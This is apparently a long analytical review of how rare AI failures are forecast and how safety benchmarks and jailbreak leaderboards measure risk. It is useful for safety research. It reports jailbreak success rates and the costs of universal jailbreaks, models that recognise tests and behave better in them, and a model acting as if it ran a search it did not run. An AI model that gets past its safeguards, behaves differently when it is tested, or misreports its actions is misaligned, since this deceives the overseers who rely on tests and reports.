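Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Sampling many answers to so many queries would have taken too much compute, so in most experiments they calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run per query.

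The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the ten highest. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The typical error over all these forecasts was a factor of 47. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

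Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For example, 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 together have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

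A separate set of experiments covered misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before users see it.

| Forecast | Typical error, line through top ten | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful sentence | 47 times | 235 times |
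| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 times | 330 times |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 12,500 times |

The small errors in the fourth row are less impressive than they look, because a model choosing between two options often gives the bad one a substantial probability, which leaves little room for a large error.

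The most realistic experiment used actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries. An answer counted as harmful if it contained a keyword from the correct instructions. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the highest value among the test queries would not rise. When the highest probability rose from below 50% among the test queries to above 50% among the later ones, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

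The forecasts were less helpful for planning a search for harmful queries. In 223 comparisons, they were used to predict whether a fixed budget would find a more harmful query if spent on many queries from a cheap model or on fewer from an expensive one. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. Their accuracy was 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

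These experiments extrapolate by a factor of about 1,000 at most. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion user queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but a bend too slight to see over a factor of 1,000 could cause a large forecasting error over a factor of a million.

### Measuring the probabilities with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer to a query, because the probability of one fixed sentence leaves out other ways of giving the same information. They add a fixed pattern to the model's internal values that makes it less likely to refuse, then sample answers from this altered model and reweight the harmful ones to correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers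 were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers don't have for most leading models.

Researchers can also use importance sampling to choose the questions. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. The failures clustered heavily around particular values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The method learned which values led to failures and tested them more often, so it needed up to 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling. It also distinguished between models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as equal. On one problem, two models with over 99.9% accuracy had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

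That saving requires a template with a few slots to vary and some failures to learn from. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to measure.

### Estimating a probability without seeing the failure

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the harder case in which ordinary sampling finds no failures. In the task they call low probability estimation, the tester must estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, using an exact input distribution and too few runs to observe the property by chance.

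Their models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as English words drawn independently. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. The researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find tokens that ranked first with a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

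Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searched for inputs that make the target token more likely and then reweighted the results. The others extrapolated from activations, the values inside the network, without looking for any input that triggers the event. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two parts and assumes the parts are independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

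Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual in 1 run in 10,000. Each will be unusual in six or seven of the 65,000 runs, but almost certainly never in the same run. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 43 combinations in which both are unusual, out of 4.3 billion, or 1 in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent. If the second part is unusual in a tenth of the runs where the first is, the true probability is 1 in 100,000, and the estimate is 1,000 times too low.

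Importance sampling gave the better estimates in these experiments, but Wu and Hilton still saw promise in extrapolation because some triggers are impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a code that nobody knows how to reverse. No search will find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives that hash's probability. They hope such methods could one day detect a model that behaves well only during training.

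The importance sampling methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which the chosen error measure is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. This weakens their comparison, because a tester would not have those probabilities in practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions without this adjustment. It used an error measure that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the tester choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. It also introduced GA-AMLS, a method that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. GA-AMLS draws its starting sample from a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs, and scores each activation by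 how far the target token is from being the model's first choice.

Without the adjustment, importance sampling did badly on the rarest tokens because it often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, and it roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did best when underestimates counted much more.

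Wu and Hilton's original error measure penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the error is p/q − log(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. A method that usually guesses high can therefore get a lower error without being more accurate. This measure may suit a developer who is checking for catastrophic failures, but not one who has to investigate every alarm.

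The "true" values are uncertain too. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion turns up about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a typical error of nearly 50%. GA-AMLS can also count activations that no text would produce. All the results come from networks with at most four layers run on random strings, so they provide little evidence so far of how well these methods would work on a chatbot.

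### Do the assumptions hold?

Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same pool. In practice the two will differ, and even small differences in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways without changing the meaning. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A forecast based only on the original question would be very misleading.

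With enough variety in the test set, forecasting becomes easier. If a share F of test queries have an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 99.9% of test queries are at or below 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries is above 10%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded questions to make such forecasts for the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the questions at random, so almost every new query had close variants in the test set. Questions on a new topic would be a harder test.

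Testers can avoid having to match real queries by inventing an input distribution, but the answer then applies only to that distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) turns random numbers into token strings and uses splitting to estimate how often these prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so it also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates changed substantially depending on which model supplied the tokens. Eshra and colleagues describe them as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

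The forecasts also assume that users don't adapt. Someone who wants a harmful answer will reword a refused query or send it again. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Jones and colleagues tested only adversaries who don't adapt, so their forecasts don't give an upper bound on what a persistent attacker can achieve.

Finally, because there are so many answers to check, another language model usually judges which are harmful. If the tested model gives a harmful answer once in a million times and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, then 10 million answers will yield about 10 real failures and about 1,000 false alarms. The straight-line method is particularly vulnerable to false alarms because it uses only the ten highest values, and a harmless query that the judge consistently misreads will be one of them.

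People can check the flagged answers by hand if they have enough examples, but examples of rare behaviour are hard to collect. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to produce likely examples of a rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples until it has real examples and then trains the model on them. That baseline can't be used if the behaviour is too rare to sample.

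### Forecasts checked against real traffic

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what its models did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, in real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

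Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual tests on prompts chosen to be difficult, the forecast was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time.

But for GPT-5.4 the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Many of the rates had barely changed, so that assumption was hard to improve on. The simulation was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers mainly need a forecast when something has changed, so this is some evidence that the method is useful, though from few cases.

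The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools respond. If the environments had matched exactly, using older conversations would have put the forecasts off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The assumption that queries stay the same therefore held fairly well from one GPT-5 model to the next, but it may not hold when a new model can do things that users had never thought to ask for.

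Using real conversations also makes it harder for the model to detect that it is being tested. A detector classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Outsiders can't use OpenAI's conversations, but a public collection from 2023 and 2024 gave forecasts that were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

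The comparison doesn't test the grader, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the measured rate. If it misses half of all deceptive replies, both figures will be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate.

The study also doesn't test forecasts of very rare failures, since it counts misbehaviour in the simulation and doesn't extrapolate. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate such rates. A developer could also sample many replies to each real conversation and extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities. The developer could check such a forecast after release, because a billion conversations would contain about 100 of these failures, but would need a grader accurate enough to find them.

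## What do the safety scores of language models measure?

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it has records of what its models did after release. Most people who choose a language model have to rely on published safety scores, which usually come from benchmarks. A typical score is the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Its meaning depends on which requests the testers sent, how they decided what counted as a refusal, and how they combined the results.

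### From prompts to a score

A safety benchmark needs a set of prompts, a judge that labels each reply, a scoring rule that turns labels into points, and a way of combining the points. Two tests can share a name and still differ in most of these. HarmBench, for example, is a collection of requests for help with harmful activities such as cybercrime and making chemical weapons. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original evaluation combined the requests with 16 attack methods, while a later leaderboard, HELM Safety, sends them unchanged. The two also use different programs to judge the replies. A model that refuses plain requests but complies under attack would score well on HELM Safety and badly on the original evaluation.

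An agent's safety score also depends on whether the judge sees the agent's actions or only its final message. The Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a December 2026 test by Arena, a company that ranks AI models, of how 15 models acting as agents responded to dangerous requests. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused in the end but had already taken an action. A judge that read only the final message would count these cases as refusals.

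The scoring rule can also hide differences between models. AIR 2024, a benchmark that draws on government regulations and company policies, gives 0 for a harmful answer, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 1 for a refusal. But its main result is the refusal rate, the share of replies that score 1 (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*). A model that refuses 80 of 100 prompts and gives ambiguous replies to the other 20 therefore gets the same 80% as one that refuses 80 and gives harmful answers to the other 20.

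Averaging safety scores over subjects hides large differences between them. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that individual models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Scores varied much more between subjects, averaging 95.7% across all the models for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

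If a benchmark contained only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched an index that also includes harmless requests about the same kinds of harm (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals.

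The index has five parts. Four are versions of public evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether a model still refuses under common attack techniques.

To see how the weighting works, suppose that refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones in an ordinary average:

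| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 66.7 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 33.3 |
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 93.3 |
| Model B | 99% | 82% | 93.3 |

A and B have the same combined score, although A answers harmful requests five times as often as B, and B refuses harmless ones almost twice as often as A. A school might prefer B, while a security firm whose staff often ask about malware might prefer A. Both would learn more from the two separate shares than from the combined score. B refuses 18% of the test's harmless requests, but this doesn't measure how often it would refuse ordinary questions, because the test's harmless requests were chosen to concern dangerous subjects.

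The first version of the index covers areas such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because the right response depends heavily on context. This narrower scope makes it easier to label replies correctly, but it also excludes some subjects on which models may do worst, as the 24.3% for privacy and impersonation suggests.

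Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety filters. This reasonably represents use by a determined attacker, who can leave the filters off. But a hospital that runs an open-weight model behind good filters may get safer behaviour than the test measured.

### Grades relative to other models

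*AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced a benchmark that grades systems. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs it, sets the grades largely by comparison. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade indicates that a system poses no more risk than a reference drawn from models available today, not that it is free of risk.

Suppose a company's chatbot gives unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts. It gets a good grade if the reference model gives unsafe answers to 4%. If a new reference model gives them to only 1%, the same chatbot gets a bad grade, although it hasn't changed. A relative grade can help a buyer choose among today's products, but it doesn't show whether any of them is safe enough.

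MLCommons acknowledges other limits of its tests. They use artificial prompts instead of messages from real malicious or vulnerable users, and each test consists of a single prompt, so they don't cover long conversations. MLCommons also warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, errors by the judge, and variation in a system's replies to the same prompt.

A second MLCommons benchmark tests systems with attacks and grades their replies by the same rules as the first. MLCommons calls the difference between a system's safety under normal conditions and under attack the "resilience gap". *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that in the first results, 35 of 39 text models received lower grades under attack, and the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system earned the top grade, Excellent,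 and three earned Very Good. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so buyers can't use these results to choose a system.

The gap can also mislead when it is reported without the two scores. A system whose safety score falls from 95% to 75% under attack has a gap of 20 points, and one whose score falls from 60% to 50% has a gap of 10. The second system has the smaller gap, but it is less safe both with and without the attack.

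### What 210 benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and recorded what each one tests and how it reports the results.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only risks defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Uses pass-or-fail shares as its main or only measure | 166 | 79% |
| Tests a single question and answer | 143 | 68% |
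| States which risks it doesn't cover | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

Of the 40 benchmarks that go beyond predefined risks, 33 look for new examples of the kinds of failure researchers already expect, and only two look for failures nobody had foreseen. A high score on most benchmarks is therefore evidence about known problems, and future failures may not be among them.

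Pass-or-fail scoring treats an insult and working instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Severity levels can help only if readers know what they mean. On a scale from 1 to 5, a level-4 failure might be slightly worse than a level-3 failure or a hundred times worse, and many scales don't specify which. Yu and colleagues point to trauma medicine, where doctors grade injuries on an established scale.

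They also want benchmark makers to report an "observed rate" instead of a "probability" of unsafe behaviour, since the rate depends on the chosen prompts. Most benchmarks mention uncertainty, but many give a single figure without a confidence interval.

One researcher classified each benchmark and a second checked the result, and Yu and colleagues treat the counts as indicative rather than exact. Their standards are also demanding. They found that AIR 2024 fully met 7 of the 37 items on their checklist, partly met 15 and failed 15. Some items, such as continuously monitoring how common each kind of request is, would be expensive for a small research group.

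An advantage of fixed, single-question tests is that everyone can run the same test on every model. A tester who changes the questions for each model may find more problems but cannot compare the models fairly.

### Weighting failures by how common requests are

A benchmark may contain as many questions about extremism as about sexual content, although users ask about one far more often. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

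weighted rate = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Here prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the category. They took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, from AIR 2024, and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Multiplying the figures they give produces the following results:

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Requests not refused, per million | Figure in the paper, per million |
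|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 | 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 | 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 | 11,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 | 1,200 |

The last two figures in the paper don't follow from its inputs. The printed value for violence is 7.5 times too high, and the one for sexual content is 7.5 times too low. Swapping the two prevalences removes both discrepancies, so the researchers probably multiplied each refusal rate by the other category's prevalence. The prevalences themselves could also be in the wrong rows, but then almost 6% of all requests would concern violence or extremism, which seems less likely.

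The error changes which category ranks worst. Violence has the lowest refusal rate, so it looks worst before any weighting, and it still ranks worst in the printed figures. In the corrected figures, sexual content ranks worst, accounting for 85% of the requests that were not refused across these four categories. The corrected figures illustrate Yu and colleagues' argument better than the printed ones do.

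The weighted rate still doesn't measure how often a model gives harmful answers. AIR 2024 counts ambiguous replies as non-refusals. A language model wrote most of its prompts and people then reviewed them, so they may be easier or harder to refuse than what users send. The calculation also ignores severity. If a bad reply about self-harm did 1,000 times as much harm as one about sexual content, self-harm would rank first, even at 11 cases per million.

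Yu and colleagues include severity in a second calculation, which estimates a company's yearly legal costs from copyright failures. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench by five-figure damages and three rough estimates:

0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 × $31,591 ≈ $13,600

The second factor is the share of queries that try to get around a model's safeguards. It is probably too high, because it includes attempts that have nothing to do with copyright. The third factor is the chance that a failure leads to legal action. The company handles 3.6 million queries a year. Yu and colleagues round the result to $10,000 and present it only as an order of magnitude.

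Weighting by exposure can also produce a figure that readers mistake for a ranking of models. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from poor replies to American teenagers about suicide attempts. The total for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times that for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, but they assigned about 20 times as many conversations to the OpenAI model. Potential harm per conversation was lower for the OpenAI model, at 0.34 compared with 0.52 for the Anthropic one. The total would help a health agency decide which company to approach first, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation.

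Some researchers object to such calculations altogether. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe's argument that AI systems fail because of complicated interactions between people, institutions and software, and that multiplying component probabilities can give false assurance. They reply that the same is true of nuclear plants and aircraft, where engineers use rough probabilities to find the largest risks and then add safety margins. This is a good defence of comparing categories that differ by a factor of 100, but it gives much less support to a claim that one model is 20% safer than another.

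It is harder to accept their suggestion that a benchmark failure rate is a lower bound on the risk in use, because a model's failure rate on dangerous prompts can be far higher than its rate in ordinary use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 19.4% of the test's violent requests, but their own method converts this to 0.15% of all requests.

### Success per attempt and over many attempts

Because attackers can repeat or reword a refused request, testers need to state whether an attack success rate refers to one attempt or to several. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

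1 − (1 − p)^k

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the success rate per attempt of attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The chemical rates are 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 2.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The biological rates are 6.2%, 3.3% and 2.9%, respectively. The table shows what the chemical rates would become over repeated attempts if the attempts were independent.

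| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |

For Gemini 4 Neon, the calculation over ten attempts is 1 − 0.943^10 = 0.444.

However, repeated attempts are often not independent. If 5.7% of attacks always worked and the rest never did, repeating an attack ten times would still succeed only 5.7% of the time. Arena tested agents by giving every model 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, five times each. The model that complied most often, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, did so in 44.2% of runs. If the runs were independent, it would have complied at least once with 95% of the requests, but it did so with only 68.3%.

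A correlation of roughly 0.5 between runs of the same request would explain this, if the requests' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With the same correlation, Gemini 4 Neon's 44% over ten attempts would fall to about 15%. This is only an illustration, since it applies a result from one model and test to another. But it shows that the number of attempts and the rate per attempt aren't enough to calculate an attacker's chances, so the tester has to make the repeated attempts and report the result.

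An attacker who repeats the same request succeeds less often than the formula predicts, because the attempts are correlated. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than it predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. A developer who suspends accounts after several suspicious requests lowers the attacker's chance of success, but a test without suspensions won't measure that benefit.

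Attackers also differ in skill. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, with an average of 133 successes each. If they sent half of the messages, their success rate would be 5.5%. The 2.8% therefore depends on who took part, and a group with more experts could have a higher success rate against the same models.

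Attack success rates also varied widely between models in the competition. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Each message counts as an attempt, so an attack that first succeeds on the 20th message has a success rate of 5%. A rate per conversation would be higher, so these figures aren't comparable with those from benchmarks that count conversations.

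### The cost of breaking a safeguard

Another measure is what an attacker has to spend. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested four models in July 2026 with a toolkit that automatically generates attacks. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. It then estimated the cost of finding one with its toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports these results:

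| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks, $58 for all fields tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated above $14,000 |

The cost of breaking a model has an advantage over an attack's success rate, because it reflects how hard the attack was to find. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time may matter little if finding it takes a year of expert work. Averaging the cost over models would be misleading, because an attacker can choose the weakest one. Doubling the cost of breaking the strongest model would do little to stop someone who could break another for $24.

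The figures measure the difficulty of one kind of search. FAR.AI based them on attackers who make little effort, and found that for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The three-quarters threshold also excludes many dangerous attacks. An attack that worked on 70% of requests wouldn't count, although a criminal may need only one answer. But the cost doesn't include checking whether the answer is correct or buying the materials to act on it, so an actual attack would cost far more than $24.

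FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Like the result of a test with no failures, the $14,000 figure shows how much searching the safeguards withstood, and a different search might succeed sooner. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard based on defences that developers already use. The standard can identify models with known weaknesses, but it can't rule out unknown ones.

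### When the judge is wrong

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Yu and colleagues argue that safety scores often measure safety only indirectly. Researchers use a set of prompts to represent "harm", then use a judge's labels in place of people's experience of the replies. Cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to about 0.24 does not necessarily halve the harm to anyone, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm.

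A judge's false alarms, which can outnumber the real failures in a forecast of rare behaviour, also distort benchmark scores. Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

| True share of harmful answers | Share that the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 3% | 4.6% |

A model that never fails appears to fail 2% of the time, and a threefold difference between the other two shrinks to a factor of 1.6. If m is the share of harmful answers that the judge misses and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags, a tester can correct the result:

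true share = (reported share − f) / (1 − m − f)

For the middle row, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.01, the correct share. But the correction needs accurate values of m and f. If the tester believed that f was 2.5%, the corrected share would be 0.4% instead of 1%. Measuring a 2% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 hand-labelled harmless answers.

Benchmark makers often check far fewer replies. For their test of replies to teenagers, Yu and colleagues compared the judge with an expert on 30 replies and found exact agreement on 77%. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 90%. Most disagreements arose when the expert saw an implied meaning, and poor replies to distressed teenagers may be hardest to detect in such cases.

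AIR 2024 reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between its judge and people. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. If 89% of replies are refusals and the labels are treated as yes or no, a kappa of 0.86 means that the judge and the people disagree on about 2.7% of all replies. That is equivalent to about a quarter of the 11% that aren't refusals.

People also disagree with each other about what is toxic. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which men rated the same replies as less toxic than women did. A judge trained to match the majority would discard the minority's view, even when the minority is the group the message attacks. More data can't resolve this, because the benchmark's makers have to choose whose standard to apply.

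### Contaminated and saturated tests

Language models train on much of the internet, so their training data may include a public benchmark's prompts. They can then learn to refuse those prompts without becoming safer on others. This is called contamination, and the 186 benchmarks with fixed data are especially vulnerable to it.

One answer is to keep the prompts secret, as Gray Swan does. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of private data from 25% to 45% in a separate index of models that make decisions, such as extracting facts from documents, partly to guard against gaming. It also added a test of whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, which can reveal that the model has memorised one version.

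If a test's prompts are private, outsiders can't check whether a prompt is ambiguous or its label is wrong. Publishing a random sample of the prompts and then replacing them would let outsiders judge the quality of the test without exposing the rest.

A test also loses value when nearly every model does well on it. Artificial Analysis dropped the safety test WildGuardTest from its decision index for this reason. Stanford AIMS Lab marks its version of HarmBench, which uses no attacks, as saturated. On its *XSTest* page, the lab gives the same label to XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. On HarmBench's 400 prompts, models that score 99% and 99.5% differ by two replies, too few to rank them.

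Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* page rates benchmarks using a list of 57 ways they can fail and 196 ways to prevent those failures. The 26 benchmarks it rated scored between 0.115 and 0.706 for reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, and only two scored above 0.5. These ratings concern known weaknesses in a benchmark's design. To find out whether a benchmark predicts harm, researchers would have to compare its scores with what models do after release, as OpenAI did with its forecasts.

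### Safety or general ability?

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which many safety benchmarks correlated with models' general capability. A plausible reason is that a more capable model better understands what a user is asking, so it can more easily tell a request for poison from a question about food safety. Its safety score may then rise even if its developer did no additional work on safety.

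A safety score can still be right despite such a correlation, because the more capable model may really make fewer of these mistakes. But the score is then poor evidence of how much the developer has invested in safeguards. A tester can get better evidence by comparing models of similar capability, or by measuring how far each model's safety score exceeds the score expected from its capability. Effective robustness applies the same idea to image classifiers. Artificial Analysis plots its Safety Index against its measure of intelligence, so readers can make this comparison by eye.

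A model's capability also affects how much harm its failures can do. Yu and colleagues note that GPT-5 could help design a weapon, but GPT-2 could not. If GPT-2 answered half of all requests for weapon designs and GPT-5 answered 1%, GPT-5 would have a much better refusal rate but could do more harm, because GPT-2's answers would be useless. Interpreting a refusal rate therefore also requires a test of what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

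### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The detector that Williams and colleagues used at OpenAI easily distinguished conventional tests from real conversations, but this doesn't show that a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.

If it does, the effect can be large. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4% of dangerous requests when it takes the user to be real, and to 0.5% when it suspects a test. It recognises 80% of test prompts and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests. Its failure rate is then

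- in the test: 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.2%
- in use: 0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 4% = 3.8%

The benchmark understates the model's failure rate by a factor of about three. Adding prompts of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 1.2% without moving the estimate closer to 3.8%. A benchmark could also overstate the failure rate, if a model complied with a dangerous request because it had inferred that nothing in the test was real.

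A model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen, so keeping prompts private doesn't solve this problem. More realistic prompts help, and both Arena and OpenAI started from real conversations. But Arena ran its agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection or real accounts, and an agent that tries to open a web page there may notice that it is being tested. Testers can measure the effect by making the same request in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use. If the refusal rates differ, the rate in the ordinary-looking setting is probably the better guide to how the model behaves in use, and the size of the difference indicates how far to distrust the model's other scores.

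## How consistent are AI agents, and can they tell when they will fail?

Most benchmark scores average over single attempts, but a company that uses an agent to process refunds needs it to get every refund right. If the agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding ten times out of ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, while its chance of succeeding at least once is almost 100%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. Pass@k suits work where someone can check every attempt and keep the best, such as searching for a proof, but pass^k is more suitable for refunds because a correct second attempt doesn't undo a wrong first one.

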